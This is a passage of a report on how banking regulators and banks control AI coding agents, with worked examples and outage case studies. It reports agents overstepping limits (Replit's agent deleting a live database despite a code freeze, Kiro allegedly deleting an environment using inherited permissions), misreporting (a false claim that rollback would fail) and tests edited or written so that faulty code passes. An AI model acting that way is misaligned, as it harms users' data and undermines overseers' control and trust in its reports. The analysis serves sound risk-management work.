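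If an agent rewrites the fraud score, the bank's specialists have to consider whether the score needs validating again, as they would if a person had rewritten it.

The agencies also withdrew several older texts. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists a 2021 statement on models that help detect money laundering and a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring, among others. The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It isn't binding, and a bank won't face criticism merely for departing from it. The agencies can still act if poor management of models leads to a breach of the law or an "unsafe or unsound" practice.

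The exclusion makes it easier for banks to keep up with new versions of their assistants, but it means the agencies' main text on checking models doesn't cover some of the models that banks are now adopting fastest. The footnote leaves each bank to choose suitable controls for these tools through its ordinary risk management. According to KPMG's *Model Risk Management*, the agencies planned to ask for information about generative and agentic AI, so the exclusion may not be permanent.

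### What can US examiners ask about agents?

On November 4, 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, filled part of the gap by announcing a framework for examiners who review banks' use of AI (OCC, *Super Intelligence*, 2026). The US administration now calls AI "super intelligence".

The OCC (2026) framework suggests classifying AI by the damage a failure could do, how much authority the AI has and how closely people oversee it, with less weight on how advanced the technology is. For example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafting. A coding agent doesn't start transactions, but its changes to payment code can determine which ones go through. By this reasoning, a bank should control the same coding agent more tightly when it works on payment code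 than when it works on the staff phone directory.

According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may document what an agent is for, which data and systems it may use, what actions it may take and when a person must step in. The framework also distinguishes between human approval before an action and human monitoring, in which a person watches the agent and can stop it. Reviewing an unattended agent's pull requests gives a bank approval over the code, but the review comes too late to stop the agent from opening a file of customer data while it works. The bank therefore also needs monitoring or a technical block.

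The framework creates no obligations for banks, but an examiner with a list of sixteen topics will probably ask about many of them, and a bank that has written nothing down will find the examination harder.

State-chartered banks can also expect examiners to ask about AI. Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. In September, the agencies' umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use when inspecting AI.

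A binding rule now makes it harder for some federal examiners to criticise a bank. On August 27, 2026, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) defined "unsafe or unsound practice" and set standards for Matters Requiring Attention, which are formal demands that a bank fix a problem. PwC's *OCC and FDIC MRA standards and Iran sanctions* (2026) describes this as a higher bar for examiners. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat wants regulators to scrap such policies and warned that they could obstruct oversight of AI-related risks. The worry is reasonable for coding agents, because a bank could review their code badly for a year before it loses any money, and until then an examiner may have little to cite except the poor reviews.

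### Suppliers, accounts and brokers

Most banks license their coding assistants from outside suppliers, so guidance on suppliers applies too. The current US guidance, which dates from 2023 and isn't binding, calls for banks to keep an inventory of all suppliers and to oversee those that support critical activities more closely. Four agencies proposed a replacement in September 2026 (Federal Reserve, *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance*, 2026). They later extended the deadline for comments to December 16 (Newsroom America, *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance*, 2026), so the 2023 guidance still applies in early December.

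The proposal would drop the category of critical activities. Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) explains that a supplier would be "higher-risk" if a disruption could lead to a non-trivial breach of the law or materially harm the bank's finances. That test suits a payment processor better than a coding assistant. If the assistant stops working for a day, developers write code by hand and customers notice nothing. The assistant is more dangerous while it is working, because it might send confidential data to the supplier or write code with a faulty check that nobody catches. A bank that considered only disruption could put the assistant in its lowest risk group. However, the proposal also tells banks to focus on the size and likelihood of the potential harm, and a careful bank would use that broader test.

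Under either text, the bank remains liable for what its suppliers do when they carry out regulated banking activities, and it can't pass that responsibility to the company that sells the agent.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the management of a company listed in the United States to assess each year whether its controls over financial reporting work. At larger companies, the outside auditor also gives an opinion on those controls. Auditors therefore look at who can change the programs that produce the accounts. If an agent edits the code that calculates interest income, the bank needs evidence that someone authorised and tested the change. An agent with a developer's access rights could be a problem even if its code has no errors, because those rights may let it change a program without approval.

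Securities brokers must also follow the rules of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry's own regulator. In June 2024, FINRA reminded firms that its rules apply whatever technology they use, so their existing duty to supervise their business covers generative AI. Its oversight report for 2026 added non-binding suggestions that firms consider how to monitor what AI agents can access, where a person should oversee them, how to track their actions and how to restrict them.

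### What does EU law require?

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has been binding on financial firms since January 17, 2025. It covers technology risk, testing, incidents and suppliers. Bundesbank's *BAIT / DORA Supervisory requirements for IT and digital operational resilience* lists 14 further acts and guidelines that supplement it. One of these, a binding regulation on managing technology risk, contains much of the detail that matters for software.

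*Orientierungshilfe zu IKT-Risiken beim Einsatz von KI in Finanzunternehmen* (2025), from Germany's financial supervisor BaFin, explains how the law applies to AI. In principle, the same rules apply to code written by people and by machines. The guidance is voluntary, and BaFin states that it doesn't define supervisory expectations. Jones Day's useful English summary, *BaFin's Expectations for ICT Risk Management and the Use of AI* (2026), has a title that makes the guidance sound stricter than it is. The duties below come from the law unless attributed to BaFin.

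A bank must record, test, assess and approve every change to its systems. The function that approves a change must be independent of those that requested and implemented it. The bank must also plan how to reverse the change if it fails, and have a procedure for emergency changes. Even an AI agent making an emergency repair to a payment system must follow that procedure, which may be faster than the usual one.

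**Testing.** Before code goes live, the bank must test it both statically, by inspecting the code, and dynamically, by running it. More important systems need more thorough testing. BaFin is particularly concerned that AI-written code may call other AI services without the developer's knowledge. Suppose a developer asks an agent for a program that sorts customers' payment messages, and the agent writes one that sends each message to an outside language model instead of using rules to sort them. The program would appear to work, but the bank would be sending customer data to a company it had never assessed. BaFin suggests static analysis as one way to find such calls, and adds that deeper checks of whether people can understand the code may provide further assurance.

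These duties also cover software that staff build outside the technology department. BaFin notes that assistants now let these staff build complex applications. If Goldman's traders had worked at a German bank, the bank would have had to put their tools for monitoring client trades through the same development process as any other software. That would have removed much of the speed that made the tools attractive.

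A bank must report major technology incidents to its supervisor. The first notice is due within four hours of the bank classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after the bank becomes aware of it. A fuller report is due within 72 hours of that notice, and a final report covering the root cause is due within a month of the fuller one. These deadlines are the same if an AI agent wrote the faulty code, but a bank that can't tell where the code came from will struggle to explain why it failed.

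**Suppliers.** Before a bank signs a contract, it must assess the supplier and the risks. BaFin notes that these can include data leaking to the supplier itself. The law requires much more when a service supports a "critical or important" function, including rights to inspect the supplier, a workable plan for leaving it and clear information about its subcontractors. A coding assistant's subcontractors can be hard to trace. For example, a bank might buy Copilot from GitHub, which can run it on a model from Anthropic, which rents computers from another company.

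It isn't obvious whether a coding assistant supports a critical function. Payments are critical, but they continue if an autocomplete tool is unavailable, so a bank could reasonably decide that the tool doesn't support a critical function. That argument is weaker if the bank relies on AI agents to repair its payment systems during an outage, because losing the agents could then prolong the outage.

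The EU's AI Act, which is also binding, doesn't list coding assistants as a high-risk use. It does list systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness. If an agent helps write such a system, the obligations depend on what the finished system does, not on how the bank wrote it. The Act also lists AI systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance, so an AI tool that ranks developers by their use of a coding assistant may be high-risk even if the assistant isn't.

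### Australia, Britain, Singapore and Hong Kong

In late 2025, the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) examined how a group of large banks, insurers and pension funds used AI, and it wrote to the whole industry on April 30, 2026. APRA (2026) found that the amount and speed of AI-assisted development were straining the firms' controls over changes and releases. The firms hadn't adapted their systems for managing access to agents, and many relied on written policies or on discovering misuse afterwards when a technical block would have prevented it. MUFG reached a similar view when it built its own version of Claude Code.

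APRA expects firms to carry out "robust security testing" across AI-generated code and to keep an inventory of AI tools. It also found that many internal audit and risk teams lacked the skills to assess AI, particularly agents and AI-assisted coding. This may be the hardest weakness to fix, because learning to judge whether developers are using a code scanner well takes an auditor much longer than the few weeks a bank needs to buy one.

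The letter isn't law, but APRA's existing standards are. One of them, CPS 230 on operational risk, has applied to all contracted service providers since July 1, 2026, according to HWL Ebsworth's *Not so fast* (2026). APRA said it wasn't proposing additional requirements "at this stage", but the lawyers Nixon, Newcomb and colleagues (2026) argue in *APRA's AI letter* that the letter's expectations go materially beyond the wording of the standards, and they seem right. APRA also threatened enforcement against firms that fail to control AI risks, so a bank would be taking a chance by treating the letter as optional.

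Since May 2024, Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority has applied its own model risk principles to banks that use internal models to calculate their capital. Its definition of a model is broader than the American one because it covers qualitative as well as quantitative output. Code could count as qualitative output, and the definition has no exception for generative AI. This makes it harder for a British bank to argue that its coding assistant isn't a model.

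In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk that cover generative AI and agents. Under its 2021 technology guidelines, no single individual should be able to write code, compile it and move it into production. This principle was written for people, but it suits unattended agents well, and a bank could apply the same limit to an agent's account. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority's August 2024 circular on generative AI dealt with services for customers, so developers' tools fall mainly under the Authority's general guidance on technology risk.

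### An agent changes a payment limit

Suppose a bank limits each customer's instant transfers to 10,000 euros a day. A product manager asks to raise the limit to 15,000 euros for business customers, and a developer gives the ticket to an unattended agent. The agent raises the limit, but while tidying the code it also changes the program to compare the limit with each payment instead of the day's total. A thief who got into a business account could then make repeated transfers of 14,000 euros in one day.

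EU law requires the approval of a change at a bank to be independent of both requesting and implementing it, so neither the product manager nor the developer may approve the change. This excludes the developer whether or not giving the agent a task counts as writing the code. The law doesn't specify the approver's job title, so the bank's own policy has to name one.

It also doesn't mention AI reviewers, so it isn't entirely clear whether a second agent could approve the change. A bank would have trouble defending that arrangement, because its management body is ultimately responsible for technology risk and a supervisor would want to know which person had judged the new limit safe.

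| | EU bank | US national bank |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | a function independent of those requesting and implementing the change (law) | whoever the bank's policy names; an examiner may ask how people oversee the agent (guidance) |
| Records | purpose, scope, timetable, tests, approval and plan for reversing the change (law) | evidence of authorisation and testing if the code affects the accounts (law); the agent's permitted uses and access (guidance) |
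| Shown to a supervisor | the change records if it asks for them, and a report on the review of the bank's technology risk framework (law) | the records an examiner asks for (law) |
| If the change fails | a report if the incident is major (law) | possible action over a breach of law or an unsafe practice (law) |

The bank must review its technology risk framework at least once a year and, as PayTechLaw's *AI in the financial sector* notes, be able to supply a report on that review in a searchable electronic format. BaFin suggests that the report can include information about AI systems. A bank might use the report to explain which systems its agents may change and what weaknesses its reviews have found. It doesn't have to send its supervisor the paperwork for every change.

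The details that must be recorded for a change don't include the agent's prompt or model version. BaFin does recommend logging AI decisions and model versions for systems that are important enough. Such logs would help if a supervisor asked why the program had stopped adding up the day's payments. The ordinary records would show who approved the change, but they might not show whether the ticket was vague or the agent had gone beyond clear instructions. The bank would need to know that to prevent the same failure from happening again.

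If thieves exploited the mistake, the bank would have to decide whether the incident was major. One of the EU's thresholds is a loss of more than 100,000 euros, which eight transfers of 14,000 euros would exceed, at 112,000 euros in total. To be major, the incident must also affect critical services and usually meet at least one more threshold, such as the share of customers affected.

None of these rules guarantees that anyone would notice the mistake before release. The bank could document the change perfectly and an independent reviewer could approve it, even if the bank had tested only single payments. In those tests, the software would correctly block a transfer of 16,000 euros and allow one of 14,000, because the mistake appears only when there are two payments on the same day.

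### Do the rules duplicate one another?

Banks have long complained that overlapping rules make them assess the same thing several times. With a coding assistant, for example, one team may examine the supplier, another the security risks and a third the model, while auditors check all their work. A bank that operates in several countries may repeat much of this for each supervisor.

US trade groups have concentrated on the supplier guidance. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Joint Trade TPRM Roundtable* (2026) sets out changes that the association and three other groups proposed in May. In their September proposal, the agencies accepted part of the broader criticism. They called the 2023 text "overly detailed" and said they wanted to focus on material risks instead of "check-the-box exercises". Under the proposal, banks could also decide not to keep extensive inventories of low-risk suppliers.

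The OCC says that examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk and that banks need not define a separate risk appetite for it. A bank can add its coding agents to its existing processes for technology and operational risk. This should prevent some duplicate work, although the framework's sixteen topics could still create a lot of paperwork if examiners treat them as a checklist.

APRA puts more of the responsibility on the firms. It found that their methods of checking AI were often fragmented, and expects them to combine their work on security, data, models, resilience and privacy. For instance, a bank could keep one record of what data an assistant sends to its supplier and use it for both the security review and the supplier review.

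Some of the overlap is worth keeping because reviews of the supplier and of the code can each catch problems the other would miss. A bank might learn from a supplier review that the supplier stores its prompts, but it would need to review the code to find the faulty payment limit.

Differences between countries are harder for any one supervisor to remove. A bank with developers in New York and London could leave its coding assistant out of its model inventory under the American guidance but still have to consider including it under the British principles, even if both teams use it on the same code.

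## What checks stand between AI-written code and production?

Regulators can require a bank to test, review and approve its changes, but none of these steps catches every fault, so a bank needs several. Limiting what an agent can access has the clearest justification, because in the best-documented failure an agent deleted a live database that it should never have been able to change. Human review catches the widest range of faults, but reviewers are struggling to keep up with the volume of code. No bank appears to have confirmed publicly that AI-written code caused an outage, although Bank of America has blamed recent glitches on the rush to patch its systems with the help of AI.

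The table lists the checks in the order in which a change meets them.

| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | an agent opening customer files or altering live systems | a harmful change that the agent is allowed to make |
| Isolated workspace | a command that would delete real data | faults that appear only with real data or on other machines |
| Label for AI-written code | nothing directly, but it helps trace a fault later | code that a developer pasted or autocompleted |
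| Automated tests | results that differ from what the tests expect | untested cases, and tests that expect the wrong result |
| Static analysis | known patterns of insecure or badly built code | a wrong business rule |
| Human review | a misread ticket, or a change nobody needs | files the author forgot, and anything the reviewer skims |
| Release approval | missing tests, a bad date, no plan for reversal | faults in code that the approver doesn't read |
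| Gradual release | common faults, before most customers meet them | rare faults and month-end faults |
| Rollback | nothing new, but it shortens a failure | payments that have already gone out |

### What can the agent reach?

Replit sells a platform on which people build software by describing it to an agent. In July 2025, the agent deleted a live database while Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was testing the platform. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable.

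Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing should change, and SaaStr counts eleven warnings to the agent in capital letters. But the freeze was only an instruction, and the agent still had direct access to live data. Lemkin's team hadn't realised that the development version and the real application shared one database.

Much of the coverage focused on the agent's statement that it had "panicked". A language model generated that text when Lemkin asked what had happened, so it is poor evidence of why the agent ran the command. The agent's output also included a false claim that a rollback wouldn't work, and Lemkin then recovered the data himself.

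The Stack called the affair a storm in a teacup because Replit had backups and a one-click restore, and the lasting damage was small. A similar mistake would be more serious at a bank, where restoring last night's copy of a payments database would lose every payment made since.

Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from live ones, improving its restore function and starting work on a planning-only mode for the agent. According to Replit's documentation, the agent now reads live data through a read-only copy. A command to delete the data would fail, but the agent could still read customer records it doesn't need, so a bank would also have to restrict what the agent can read.

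Limits that are too tight can prevent an agent from checking its code. In Microsoft's .NET runtime project, the unattended agent worked behind a firewall that blocked most outside resources by default. At first it couldn't download the packages it needed to build the software, so it proposed fixes it couldn't compile. The team then opened access to the package sources the build required. It is sensible for a bank, too, to start with almost no access and add what the work needs, though the restrictions may make the agent look like a failure in the first few weeks.

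An isolated workspace is a separate copy of the code and its surroundings in which mistakes can't damage anything real. It never matches the real environment exactly. The .NET agent's workspace ran on Linux, so the agent couldn't compile code meant only for Windows. Partly for this reason, one change involving Windows' cryptography software took more than 20 commits, and the team eventually abandoned it. In a bank, the difference is more likely to be in the data. A test copy with 1,000 invented customers may not include a 17-year-old with a joint account, and the fee exemption could fail for that customer.

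### Can a bank label AI-written code?

AI-written code is easy to label when it comes from an unattended agent, which works under its own account name, but hard to label in almost every other case. In the .NET project, the agent's account opened 14% of the pull requests. But Toub, the engineer who described the project, gathers from colleagues that most of the team's pull requests now involve significant use of AI. A label based on account names would therefore miss much of the AI's contribution.

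Firms can use software to try to detect AI-written code, as Daniotti et al. did to estimate how common it was on GitHub. Detection errors have little effect on a national estimate but are a serious problem when checking one developer's change. If a detector wrongly flags 5% of human-written functions, a developer who writes ten by hand has a 40% chance of at least one false flag (1 − 0.95^10 = 0.40).

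A bank can ask developers to declare when they have used AI. It would need to define what counts, since an assistant may draft a function that the developer then half rewrites. Developers may also leave out the declaration if they expect it to bring extra questions.

Even an incomplete label is useful. If a bank learns that one version of a model tends to mishandle rounding, it can find the pull requests from agents running on that version and compare their failure rate with that of other changes.

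### Tests and static analysis

Tests check whether software does what somebody expected, so they protect a bank less when an agent writes both the code and the tests. In the .NET project, test code made up 66% of the lines in the agent's merged pull requests, compared with 50% in a sample of 500 pull requests by people.

Microsoft's engineers found that the agent sometimes wrote tests that treated an existing bug as correct behaviour. Suppose the bank's program charges the instant-transfer fee at exactly 1,000 euros, when it should charge only above that. An agent asked to add tests may write one that expects the charge. A developer who later fixes the bug will see that test fail and may conclude that the fix is wrong.

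Edits to existing tests deserve particular attention. In one case, Toub had the agent make the software reject certain search patterns that it had always accepted. The agent had to change some existing tests to make them pass. When Toub read those edits, he realised that the old behaviour was deliberate, and the team dropped the idea. A bank could require a person to approve every edit to an existing test separately. This takes little effort and works equally well for code written by people or by AI.

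Tests also tend to cover only what the ticket describes. A .NET engineer reported that a decoding function failed when its input contained spaces and there was little room for the output. The agent fixed that case, then added more tests when reviewers asked for them. The engineer later found other versions of the same fault that neither the fix nor the added tests had covered.

Yadav (2026), in *AI-assisted code creates new kinds of risk for payment infrastructure*, argues that payment code can now change faster than anyone can check its reliability, so banks need new ways to verify it. One established technique that would help is to write down a rule that must always hold, such as "no customer sends more than the daily limit", and have a program test it on thousands of random sequences of payments instead of chosen examples. If an agent wrote code that compared the limit with each payment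 instead of the day's total, this would probably expose the mistake. The technique works only if a person has written the rule correctly.

Static analysis needs no examples, and it is good at finding familiar weaknesses, such as a password stored in a file. There is little evidence that it prevents failures in AI-written code. The study of projects that adopted Cursor counted static analysis warnings but didn't track which ones turned into bugs. Tidy code can also be wrong. David Loker of CodeRabbit, which sells automated code review, told Fortune (2026) about code from an assistant that looked perfectly valid but had a faulty basis.

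### How much can human reviewers catch?

A human reviewer can ask whether the bank should make the change, which no test can do. The reviewer also shares responsibility for the result. Microsoft's .NET team remains fully responsible for everything it releases, and its AI agent opens a pull request only when someone authorized to approve changes asks for one. Deutsche Bank similarly holds developers responsible for the code they commit.

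However, the person who requests a change can also review it. On a Saturday in October 2025, Toub spent an hour assigning more than 20 tasks to the agent from a phone, and by evening had reviewed 22 pull requests. In a bank, Toub's review wouldn't count as independent, so a colleague would have had to review all 22 as well.

Some of those reviews were quick. It took about ten minutes to review a fix for a fault that appeared only when two parts of a program ran at once. Another fix, a single line, took five minutes to check, although finding the fault by hand might have taken a day. Reviewing a small change can take far less time than writing it would have, if the problem is well understood.

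Harder changes put more strain on review. A week after Toub opened nine pull requests from a plane, three were still open, partly because reviewers hadn't reached them despite reminders. Toub thinks developers can open fewer pull requests, speed up review or accept lower quality. Toub rules out lower quality and thinks opening fewer pull requests would waste what AI can do. For a bank, though, opening fewer is a reasonable choice. It could limit how many agent-written pull requests each developer may have waiting for review, so that developers who want to start more work have to help clear the queue.

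A limit on the number of lines would be less useful. In the .NET project, 80% of agent changes of up to ten lines were merged, compared with 64% of those of 101 to 500 lines and 72% of those above 1,000 lines. The largest changes were often mechanical, such as updating a standard table of characters. A one-line edit to a payment limit can do much more harm than these. Requiring each pull request to have a single purpose would probably help reviewers more.

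Reviewers also have trouble noticing what a change leaves out. Toub asked the agent to remove some obsolete markers throughout the code. It changed 112 files, but at first it searched only part of the project and missed many markers in the tests. Toub had to tell it to search everything. The leftover markers were harmless, but if they had been old copies of a fee rule, some customers would have kept paying the old fee.

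An anonymous Amazon engineer told Fortune that people rely on AI so heavily that they "stop reviewing the code altogether". This is one person's impression and doesn't show how common the problem is.

The .NET team later reversed a slightly smaller share of the agent's merged pull requests than of the others. This is reassuring, but the team reversed only three of the agent's pull requests, so the agent's true rate could plausibly be as low as 0.1% or as high as 1.6%, twice the rate for other code. The count also leaves out faults that the team fixed with a new change instead of a reversal. Because it covers only faults that got past review, it can't show what share of all faults the reviewers caught.

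A bank could test how well reviewers catch faults in short and long changes by planting known faults in a sample of pull requests, after telling reviewers that it will do so. If reviewers find 45 of 50 faults in short changes but only 25 of 50 in long ones, the bank has a good reason to make developers split up their work. Before release, it would have to remove any planted faults that reviewers missed.

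### Do AI reviewers help?

An AI reviewer reads a pull request and comments on it, as a colleague would. Every pull request in the .NET project now gets an AI review automatically, whoever wrote it. Toub reports that these reviews catch real problems, but doesn't say how many they find or miss.

The online pharmacy 1mg built a more elaborate system. Kumar and colleagues describe six agents that work in parallel, checking things such as security, errors and business logic. A further step then removes duplicate and invalid comments. The system also takes in the ticket, so it can compare the code with the original request. A human reviewer then considers the code and the comments before anyone merges the code.

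The study's main result is that reviews took 31.8% less time, but this is weak evidence that AI review saves time. The study compares September 2024 to February 2025 with the following six months, and the AI reviewer was running in both periods. In March 2025, engineers also got an assistant for writing code. Wider use of the reviewer may have shortened reviews, but so may the coding assistant or any other difference between the two periods.

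Kumar and colleagues also cite a controlled experiment with more than 200 engineers, in which an AI reviewer cut the average review time by 23%. This is better evidence that AI speeds up review, but it doesn't show whether reviewers found as many faults, since a person who trusts the AI's comments and skims the rest would also finish sooner.

Another study cited by Kumar and colleagues, of more than 22,000 AI comments in 178 projects, found that developers were most likely to act on comments that were short, included code and had been requested by a person. If a bank has an AI reviewer comment on everything, its developers may learn to ignore it.

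It is harder to establish whether an AI reviewer shares the author's blind spots, but there is good reason to expect some overlap. A coding agent usually tests and corrects its own work before it opens a pull request, so the faults that remain are disproportionately ones its model misses. A second copy of the model may also misread an ambiguous ticket in the same way.

A model can sometimes find problems in its own work, so the overlap can't be complete. In one of Toub's nine pull requests from the plane, the agent tried a new way of storing shared data. It warned in the description against merging the change because the design didn't suit the purpose, and the team closed the pull request.

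How much a second reviewer adds depends heavily on how many of the same faults both reviewers find. Suppose a person finds 60 of 100 faults and an AI reviewer finds 50. If the AI is equally likely to find the faults the person caught and the ones the person missed, together they find 80. If it finds only faults the person also found, the total stays at 60. The same reasoning applies when AI both writes and reviews the code. Using a different company's model for the review may reduce the overlap, though models from different companies learn from much of the same public code.

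For now, a bank should use AI review only in addition to a person's approval. The AI reviewer should get the original ticket instead of the author's summary, which may contain the same mistake as the code.

### Approval, gradual release and rollback

The person who approves a release considers its timing and how it could be reversed, as well as the code. They can postpone a correct fee change because the bank is updating its tax calculations the same night, or refuse it because nobody has explained how to reverse it.

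Approvers can get overloaded just as reviewers can, and recent outages at American banks are a warning. Bank of America, Wells Fargo and JPMorgan Chase all had outages in the same week of November 2026 (Forlini, 2026, *A failure of implementation*). A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked them to botched patches for security flaws that AI had found. AI tools are now finding such flaws very quickly. Microsoft's monthly update fixed about 1,400 in October, up from about 170 a year earlier (Stanciuc, 2026, *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*). Bank of America had 3,000 of its own staff and 1,000 contractors working on patches.

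Amit Shah, who runs an AI company, told Forlini that the person approving a patch "sees a recommendation, not the systems it touches". Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance said staff don't always have time to test every update fully, but he thinks the disruption is necessary and compares it to closing a bridge to repair a crack. If attackers can find the same flaw, each extra day spent on approval leaves customers exposed, so a bank needs a fast route for security fixes that still includes the most important tests.

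Part of this explanation is well supported. *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages* (Betz, 2026) reports that the chief executive, Brian Moynihan, publicly attributed recent glitches to real-time AI cybersecurity patching. US officials have also blamed the push to fix vulnerabilities, according to ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026). The report that bank executives told Congress the same thing relies on three unnamed people, and Stanciuc's outlet hadn't verified it. None of these accounts establishes that AI wrote the faulty patches, so the outages are better evidence about hurried changes than about AI-written code.

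A gradual release limits the damage from faults the approver missed. A bank with a million customers might apply the new fee program to 1% of them first, or 10,000 people. If a fault affects one customer in 1,000 each day, it would affect about ten of them on the first day. If it affects one in a million, the bank would wait an average of 100 days to see it once. A week's trial could also miss a fault in the month-end run.

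Rollback returns the software to its previous version. It is quick when only code has changed, but it can't recall a payment to another bank or refund a wrong fee. The bank therefore needs a way to find and correct every transaction that the faulty version handled. It should rehearse this to discover any problems with the backup before an outage.

### What happened at Amazon?

Two sets of Amazon outages have become the standard examples of AI coding gone wrong, but Amazon disputes much of what newspapers reported about both.

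The first outage happened in December 2025 and affected Cost Explorer, a service that shows cloud customers their spending. According to The Decoder, the Financial Times reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The outage reportedly lasted 13 hours. Tech Newsday's *AWS outage tied to AI coding assistant's mistake* (2026) adds that Kiro normally needed approval from two people but had inherited its operator's wider permissions.

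Amazon confirms that that one service was interrupted in one region, but blames user error, specifically a misconfigured access role. It says the same thing could happen with any tool. A spokesperson also said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that users decide what it may do, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*.

In both accounts, somebody or something had more access than it should have. Amazon's statement doesn't address whether Kiro deleted anything, so that claim remains an allegation by unnamed employees. If they are right, both explanations could be true, because the wide permissions would have allowed the deletion and the agent would have carried it out. Amazon has since required peer review for access to live systems, which is a good remedy in either case. The employees also described a second outage involving another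 Amazon AI tool, a claim Amazon calls "entirely false".

The second set of outages hit Amazon's shopping site in March 2026. One lasted about six hours and kept customers from checking out. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the Financial Times saw two versions of an internal document. The first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, but someone removed that reference before a meeting about the outages. Outsiders can't tell whether the removal was meant to protect the company's image or to correct a mistake.

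Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed wrong advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also said its systems had let the error have a broader impact than it should have, which supports gradual release and similar limits regardless of AI's role.

A similar outage at a bank would be a "regulatory event", according to Bradley Leimer, a consultant quoted in American Banker's *Amazon's vibe coding went awry. There are lessons for bankers*.

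The nearest thing to a confirmed case in finance is Moonwell, a cryptocurrency lending service that is not a bank. It lost $1.78 million in February 2026, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell* (2026). Code co-written with AI greatly undervalued a currency that customers had pledged against their loans, which triggered forced sales. A human developer could have made the same error, according to the OECD's entry, which is itself partly AI-generated. A check that rejected implausible prices might have caught it in either case.

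### Should AI-written changes need extra approval?

According to Rogelberg (2026), in *'Proceed with caution'*, the Financial Times also reported that Amazon would require senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon denies introducing such a rule. But Roytburg cites a CNBC report that Dave Treadwell, the executive responsible, planned "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop. The reports started a useful debate about whether AI-written code needs its own checks.

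Supporters of extra approval can argue that review has long relied on the author understanding the code. A developer who spent two days writing a fee rule has thought about the edge cases and can answer questions about them, but a junior developer who got the same rule from an agent in ten minutes may not be able to, even if the code looks just as good. A senior engineer who asks for an explanation would discover this before release. Extra approval also slows changes while a bank is still learning how its agents fail, and the bank can relax the requirement later.

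The opposing view is that all code should go through the same checks, and that the developer who commits it should be responsible for the result. A faulty payment limit does customers the same harm whether a person or an AI assistant wrote it. A separate rule for AI-written code could weaken the review of human code by suggesting that it needs less care. Developers can also avoid the extra step by not mentioning the assistant, which would leave the bank knowing less about its code than before.

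The best argument for applying the same checks to all code is that AI-written code is hard to tell apart from human-written code. If most changes already involve some AI, requiring senior engineers to approve every AI-assisted change would make them a bottleneck. Suppose a bank makes 1,000 changes a month, 700 involve AI, and each of those takes a senior engineer 20 minutes to approve. Approvals would then take about 233 hours a month, or roughly one and a half full-time engineers. The rule could also miss important cases. In Amazon's account of its March outage, the engineer acted on an AI tool's advice but no AI-written code was involved, so a rule about such code wouldn't have applied.

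Applying the same checks to AI-written and human-written code seems better for a bank than having separate ones, provided that the checks get stricter as the possible harm increases. A change to a payment limit should have a second expert reviewer whether a person or an agent wrote it, while a change to the staff phone directory does not need one. Changes made by unattended agents justify one exception, because nobody may have watched the agents work and their account names make them easy to identify. The bank can require the developer who assigned the task to read and explain the code, and then have somebody else approve it.
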